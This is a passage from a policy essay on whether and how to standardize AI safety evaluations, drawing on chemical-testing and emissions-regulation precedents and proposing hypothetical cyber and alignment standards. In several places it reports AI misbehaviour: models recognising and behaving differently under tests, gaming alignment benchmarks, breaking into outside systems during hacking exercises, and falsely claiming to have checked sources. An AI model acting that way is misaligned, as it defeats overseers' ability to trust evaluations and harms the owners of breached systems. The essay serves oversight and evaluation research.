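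The most direct evidence would come from forecasting a model's behaviour and checking the forecasts after release, as OpenAI has begun to do for chat. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that the usage data companies already collect, such as clicks and completed tasks, do not validate claims about alignment. Validating those claims requires looking for the misbehaviour itself. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, call for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

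Evaluations are harder to check against serious incidents than against everyday misbehaviour, because serious incidents are few and developers may not notice them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as those four.

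## Should AI evaluations be standardized now, and in what form?

Researchers may need years to find out how well AI safety tests predict serious harm, and legislators and standards bodies are not waiting for the results. Chemical regulators have been in the same position, but their experience is a useful guide only where testing a model resembles testing a chemical.

### How far does the comparison with chemicals hold?

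Chemical testing and AI safety evaluation differ most in their reference material. ECVAM, the European centre for alternatives to animal tests, took almost a year to find 60 chemicals with known effects on skin. Nobody could assemble 60 AI models whose danger is known. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, standards in mature measurement sciences rest on traceable calibration, meaning that a laboratory can link its readings step by step to an accepted reference. Few AI safety benchmarks attempt this. One exception is MEDFAIR, which ties measures of fairness to established measures of clinical performance.

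A chemical also stays the same, so a good study of it remains useful for decades. An AI evaluation result applies to one version of a model with particular tools, and the developer may replace that version within months.

Unlike a chemical, a model can sometimes recognise a test. The nearest industrial precedent is Volkswagen's diesel engines. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how the company programmed them to run cleanly during laboratory tests and then switch to a dirtier mode. On the road they emitted more than 40 times the permitted pollution, and the company got away with it for nearly seven years. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a model might behave differently in tests without anyone having intended it, and an inspector could not find the cause by reading its code.

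Some AI test questions also have to stay secret for longer than the details of a chemical trial. The organisers of a chemical trial can reveal the coded substances afterwards, because this doesn't change how rabbits react in later tests. But later AI models may learn published questions during training, so testers have to keep some secret, and outsiders can't check those.

In other ways the two fields are alike. Toxicologists can't poison volunteers and AI testers can't ask people to build weapons, so both measure a substitute for the harm. In both fields, small differences in procedure change the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment. Both fields also apply old tests to new kinds of objects. An agent that works for hours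 with its own tools may be as far outside the proven range of a chatbot test as nanotubes were outside that of a dye test.

Developers can store AI models and run them again, which gives AI testers a large advantage. A toxicologist needs fresh animals or cells to compare a new test with an old one, but an AI tester can run a new automated test on several years of stored models. Switching tests therefore need not destroy the historical record, which removes one cause of lock-in. A stored model also can't have memorised questions written after its training ended.

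Stored models can also serve as references for checking new tests. Claude Mythos 5 broke into outside systems during a hacking exercise, so it should score badly on any new test of whether models respect boundaries.

This advantage is limited because developers control access to their old models, and uplift studies need new volunteers every time. A test that works on older models may also fail on newer ones that are better at recognising tests.

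### The case for standardizing tests now

When each company picks its own tests, nobody can compare the results, and a company can drop a test that its next model would fail. A common test would address both problems. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues for public, standardized tests as soon as possible. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST, the federal standards agency, in 2023, and now runs Axiomatic AI, and so has a business interest in the subject.

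Taylor wants NIST's AI centre to publish a set of tests alongside the government's classified cyber benchmark, starting with biodefence, child safety and the origin of synthetic material. Government agencies could use their purchasing to give the tests force without a new law, by requiring sellers to show which properties have been checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. NIST has validated cryptographic products under the FIPS 140 standard since 1995, and Taylor credits that programme with building a market for trustworthy products.

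Taylor also compares AI with chip-making, where a manufacturer that tests a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line learns that the wafer has failed, but not which step went wrong. Most testing of frontier models still happens at the end of development. Taylor therefore wants government engineers to work alongside the developers' teams, and says the 2023 effort lacked the money and access to do so.

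Waiting to standardize also has drawbacks. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that the evidence on AI is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. More time will not correct that bias unless companies are made to disclose more.

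Use can also expose a test's faults. Researchers could show how inconsistently laboratories graded eye irritation only because the laboratories had followed one guideline.

The argument about self-chosen tests is the strongest of these, and the comparison with cryptography is weaker. Critics object that public tests would show adversaries what to evade, and Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public. But publishing a test question can change how well a model answers it, whereas an algorithm works just as well once it is public. Regulators could publish their methods and keep the questions private, which would preserve much of what Taylor wants. The comparison is also weak because engineers can specify what a cryptographic product must do, but nobody has an equally clear specification for a model that can't help with a biological weapon.

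### The case for waiting

An official test reassures people whether or not it works. If it misses most of the dangerous models, a pass is very weak evidence that a model is safe, but a company can still cite it in court or in an advertisement, as cigarette makers cited tar and nicotine readings "by FTC Method".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" loss-of-control risk is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. Companies also seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to check.

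Pass marks also need a justification. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) analyses the first version of Anthropic's safety framework as a measurement model, a way of inferring the level of risk, which can't be observed, from things that can, such as test results. The framework described a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh objects that such figures lack a rigorous justification, and that a company could argue for a higher figure to put its own model in a lower risk class.

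Once a rule contains a number, people come to rely on it, which can make it hard to replace. The European Union still limits cigarette tar using a measurement method that the US Federal Trade Commission abandoned in 2008. An AI pass mark could last just as long if it were written into law, and developers would have a reason to train for it from the first day.

These are good reasons to delay pass marks, but weaker reasons to delay everything else. Companies will keep releasing models, and someone will decide each time whether the model is safe enough. If governments set no rules in the meantime, companies will use their own tests, as they do now. Researchers would also lack the data to establish validity, because each company would report different things in different ways.

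### The case for reporting and procedure first

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

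Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the EU fully met nine and the United States only one, having a government AI institute. California and New York have since adopted several, including incident reports. One objection is that such rules could lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence should inform policy in this way.

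#### A standard for reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for reporting evaluations. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and it draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test relates to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It gives a sample question, the number of questions and the grading method. It identifies the exact model, the safeguards that were active and how hard its testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. It reports uncertainty, and either compares the model with people or explains why it did not. The developer also states what evidence would have changed its conclusions and whether it decided this in advance. Finally,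 it reports how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

Small omissions can make a score impossible to interpret. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about it would compare o3's score with the wrong results. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

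STREAM's item on ruling a capability in or out would improve validity the most. If xAI had reported its MASK honesty score in this format, it would have had to explain what a dishonesty rate of 0.49 ruled out. But as McCaslin and colleagues stress, STREAM measures the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a useless test.

#### Declaring the assumptions

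Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, go further. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They want regulators to require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability depends on three:

- The testers have considered every relevant threat.
- A model that fails the substitute task would also fail the dangerous one.
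- The testers have brought out everything the model can do.

Testers can easily get the second of these wrong. For example, a test of laboratory troubleshooting can't rule out the risk that a model will help an attacker, because a model that fails it might still help by a route that needs no troubleshooting.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because experts can study what human attackers would try. They see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods that no person has considered. Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for testers to notice them. Nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap between the two, or how long it will be.

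Under the proposal, outside experts would review developers' justifications for the assumptions behind their tests, and development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. Stopping development over inadequate justifications turns a reporting rule into a very strict limit on development itself. If nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions, fully enforcing that limit would halt most work on frontier models. Some people want that outcome, but a government should decide on it openly, not adopt it as a detail of testing policy. A regulator could adopt only the milder part of the proposal and give a developer no credit for a good result until it has justified the assumptions behind that result.

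Standardizing reporting first would not resolve one of the original complaints, because a company could still choose a convenient test and describe it honestly. Better reports would at least make that choice visible and help researchers judge which tests deserve wider use.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the difficulty behind this disagreement. Early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

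People who want common tests now fear that governments will lose control of AI while they wait. Those who want to wait have a similar fear about the tests, which are easiest to change early on, before anyone knows what is wrong with them. Others favour starting with reporting, which they hope will produce knowledge without locking much in.

A simple inequality shows where they disagree. Suppose a proposed test has a probability *v* of being sound, and that finding out would take *T* years. If the test is sound, using it does an amount of good *b* each year. If it is unsound, it does an amount of harm *h* each year until regulators remove it, which takes *L* years. Adopting the test now is better than waiting when

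*v* × *b* × *T* > (1 − *v*) × *h* × *L*.

If the test is as likely to be sound as not and *b* equals *h*, regulators should adopt it when *T* is longer than *L*. For example, if validation takes five years, they should adopt the test if a bad one could be removed in one year, but wait if removal would take 21 years, as it did for the original LD50 guideline. Nobody can measure *b* or *h* for an AI test, and the inequality leaves out anything people learn by using one. But regulators can influence *L* through how they write the standard. Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open, making decisions easier to correct and managing entrenchment.

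### Expiry dates and money for validation

One way to shorten *L* is to make a test's official status provisional. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) outlines a model from drug regulation called adaptive licensing. The regulator approves a drug earlier, but only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk, then adjusts the licence using data from registries and health records. A provisional AI test could support a few limited decisions at first, while officials collect evidence on how well it works.

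Agencies often don't follow through on promises to review their rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives for revisiting existing rules. Only five both committed an agency to reconsider its policy and gathered new knowledge for the purpose. Six others had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any took place.

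An expiry date is harder to ignore than a review date, because the test loses its status if officials do nothing. But a company whose next model is likely to fail would have a reason to lobby for a delay in renewing the test. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to keep running the test and reporting the results after the expiry date. Bad results would still count, but nobody could cite a good result as evidence of compliance.

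Someone also has to fund the evidence. The best precedent McCray and colleagues found is the American standard for airborne particles. Congress required EPA to review its air standards every five years. The agency often ran late and began several reviews only after lawsuits. But Congress also gave it more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and scientific advisers helped plan a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The standard originally covered all suspended particles, because early concern was about visible black smoke. When studies linked smaller particles most strongly to disease, the agency turned to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. AI testers likewise need to replace convenient proxies with ones closer to the harm.

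AI evaluation has no comparable funding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that independent groups and government institutes lack the resources to keep pace with frontier models, and calls for sustained funding instead of one-time grants. A levy on developers could provide it if a public body controlled the money. Research can become an excuse for postponing a decision, so the funding should be paired with an expiry date for the test.

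### Stating what a test covers

A standard should specify the conditions under which a test's results apply. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives an example of two evaluations that differ in this way. One may measure how a model responds to a single request, and the other how it responds when a user asks the same thing in hundreds of different ways. A good result on single requests is no evidence that the model would withstand a determined attacker.

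A standard can also specify which conclusions a result supports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) does this for experiments that compare people with and without access to AI. Besides 33 guidelines, it has a table of what each kind of validity does and does not allow a researcher to conclude. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends the simpler practice of asking what an experiment actually measured and what claims that supports.

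Busy officials may ignore a test's stated limits. Governments had to accept negative results from bacterial tests of nanomaterials even when the particles might never have entered the bacteria. The limits therefore need legal force, so that a good result from outside the test's proven range does not count. Companies and regulators will still argue about whether a new model falls inside that range, and the developer should have to show that it does.

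### Requirements instead of named tests

A regulator can specify what a test must achieve and leave the choice of test open. For example, it could accept any alignment test that detects at least 18 of 20 models that researchers have secretly trained to misbehave. Developers could then adopt a better test without waiting for a new law. OECD performance standards for skin tests work similarly, using a list of reference chemicals instead of models.

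The danger is that developers will do only what the requirement demands. Coglianese and Nash warn that performance-based rules are only as effective as the tests that regulators use to verify performance. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, describes a case from the 1990s similar to Volkswagen's. Makers of truck engines had to pass a laboratory test under more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. They built engines that passed, but allegedly had the onboard computers change the fuel mix after some time on the road. Coglianese and Nash put the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. They think the EPA could readily have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal from that experience.

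An AI developer could similarly adjust its test until it caught the planted models and little else. Whoever holds those models should therefore replace them regularly and vary the kind of misbehaviour. Twenty models are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A test that detects 18 of 20 could have a true detection rate as low as about 72% (with 95% confidence), even if the planted models resembled real ones perfectly.

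### Private questions

Testers can make memorisation less useful by changing the questions. LiveCodeBench, for instance, uses recent problems from programming competitions. ISED recommends keeping part of every test set private and comparing scores on the two parts. If a model gets 85% on the public questions and 70% on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones. ISED thinks testers have to keep a large share of the questions private to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training data.

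New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Evaluators can correct for this by running stored older models on the new questions. Suppose an old model scores 60% on last year's questions and 50% on this year's. A new model that scores 55% on this year's questions has outperformed it, even though 55% is lower than the old model's score last year.

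A private test question can leak whenever it is used, because a developer that runs its own model can record whatever the tester sends. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of a possible solution, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The trial uses cryptographically secure environments, which could in principle hide the questions from the developer and the model's inner workings from the tester.

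Too much secrecy prevents criticism. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested records of the American framework for evaluating frontier models and sued to obtain them. The government released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Testers could avoid permanent secrecy by publishing questions when they retire them, as the organisers of a ring trial reveal their coded chemicals. An independent body could check questions that are too dangerous to publish and report on their quality, much as McCaslin and colleagues propose.

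### Who checks the test?

A company that builds a test, runs it and profits from a good result shouldn't be the only judge of whether the test works. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Under its conditions, companies would not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or tie payment to their findings. Evaluators would control what they publish, apart from limited redactions, and have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff. They would also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their findings are unfavourable.

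These conditions are demanding, and companies may offer less. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading developers, that would test models they volunteer. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Funding the body through a public levy would avoid some of that conflict of interest.

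Evaluating a model is also a different job from validating a test, and a standard needs both. An evaluator who has spent a year building a set of scenarios has a stake in how well those scenarios are regarded, much as the inventor of a toxicity test does in the test. Someone else should choose the reference models, examine the errors and decide what conclusions the results can support.

The validator would also need information from outside the company. In 2026, a system running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Taylor, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, and OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own tests. A validator with access only to OpenAI's records might have learned of this failure late or not at all.

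### Treating good and bad results differently

Many safety tests, like the acidity test for eye damage, are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A rule can therefore require action after a bad result without treating a good one as proof of safety. Kasirzadeh makes a related recommendation, that developers place a model in a higher risk class even when its estimated risk is somewhat below the usual threshold.

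The drawback is many false alarms. If a developer runs ten independent tests and each wrongly flags 10% of safe models, about 65% of safe models will fail at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A ban after a single failure would stop most safe models. The response should start with a small step, such as a repeat test by outsiders or temporary safeguards, and become stricter as the evidence grows.

Developers may also put less effort into testing if a good result earns them nothing and a bad one costs them money. The standard has to set a minimum level of effort, including the tools and number of attempts, and let the independent evaluator exceed it. Kasirzadeh suggests linking a developer's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies its models' risks. Developers would then pay more for missing a danger, although for very rare harms the payment might come too late to influence anyone.

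### A cyber standard and an alignment standard

The same features lead to different standards for hacking and for alignment because the evidence differs. The table describes two hypothetical standards, with illustrative time limits and thresholds.

| | Cyber standard | Alignment standard |
|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | Shared hacking tasks, with three levels of ability that trigger action | Reporting, procedure and forecasts made before release, with no pass mark |
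| Expiry | Good results lose official weight after 12 months unless regulators renew the test | Scenarios expire after six months, while reporting duties continue |
| Domain of applicability | Stated tools, budget and number of attempts | Stated kinds of work; results from chat don't cover agents |
| Paid validation | Compare scores with attacks and software flaws recorded after release | Compare forecasts with behaviour after release |
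| What the test must achieve | Rank stored models whose hacking ability is already well known | Detect most planted models, and flag stored models with known serious incidents |
| Private items | New flaws every three months, published after repair | New scenarios held by the validator; developers declare any similar training data |
| After a bad result | Stronger safeguards and early access for defenders | Investigation, closer monitoring and fewer permissions for agents |
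| What a good result supports | "The model did not succeed with these tools and this budget" | "We saw no misbehaviour in this many runs of these situations" |

In the cyber standard, a model would reach level one by building a working exploit after testers described a flaw to it. It would reach level two by finding and exploiting a flaw without help, and level three by breaking into a realistic network with active defenders. One verified success would be enough at each level, so broken tasks would affect the result less than they would with a percentage pass mark.

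The leading models have probably passed level one already, so its main use would be to require basic safeguards from everyone. The higher levels would distinguish between models, but there is no convincing public test for level three yet. Regulators could adopt the first two levels provisionally and fund work on the third. In any case, they should publish the method so that developers can dispute results and researchers can notice if the tasks stop resembling real attacks.

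The alignment standard would specify much less. Before releasing a model, the developer would register a forecast of how often the model would misbehave in particular ways, such as falsely claiming to have checked a source. After release, an independent evaluator would count these misbehaviours in a sample of real use. The evaluator would use a grader that the developer had not built, because a shared grader's mistakes could affect both the forecast and the count and so go unnoticed. OpenAI's work on simulated conversations suggests that this is feasible for chat. A developer whose forecasts were badly wrong would have to explain why and would lose the right to cite them.

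For rare and serious behaviour, the standard would rely on the planted models and on stored models such as Mythos 5. A handful of cases can reveal a bad test but isn't enough to certify a good one, so regulators should add to the collection after every serious incident. They should also keep some incidents confidential until testers have run their existing tests on the models involved. Otherwise, testers will write scenarios around the last failure, and a high detection rate will reflect only their knowledge of that failure.
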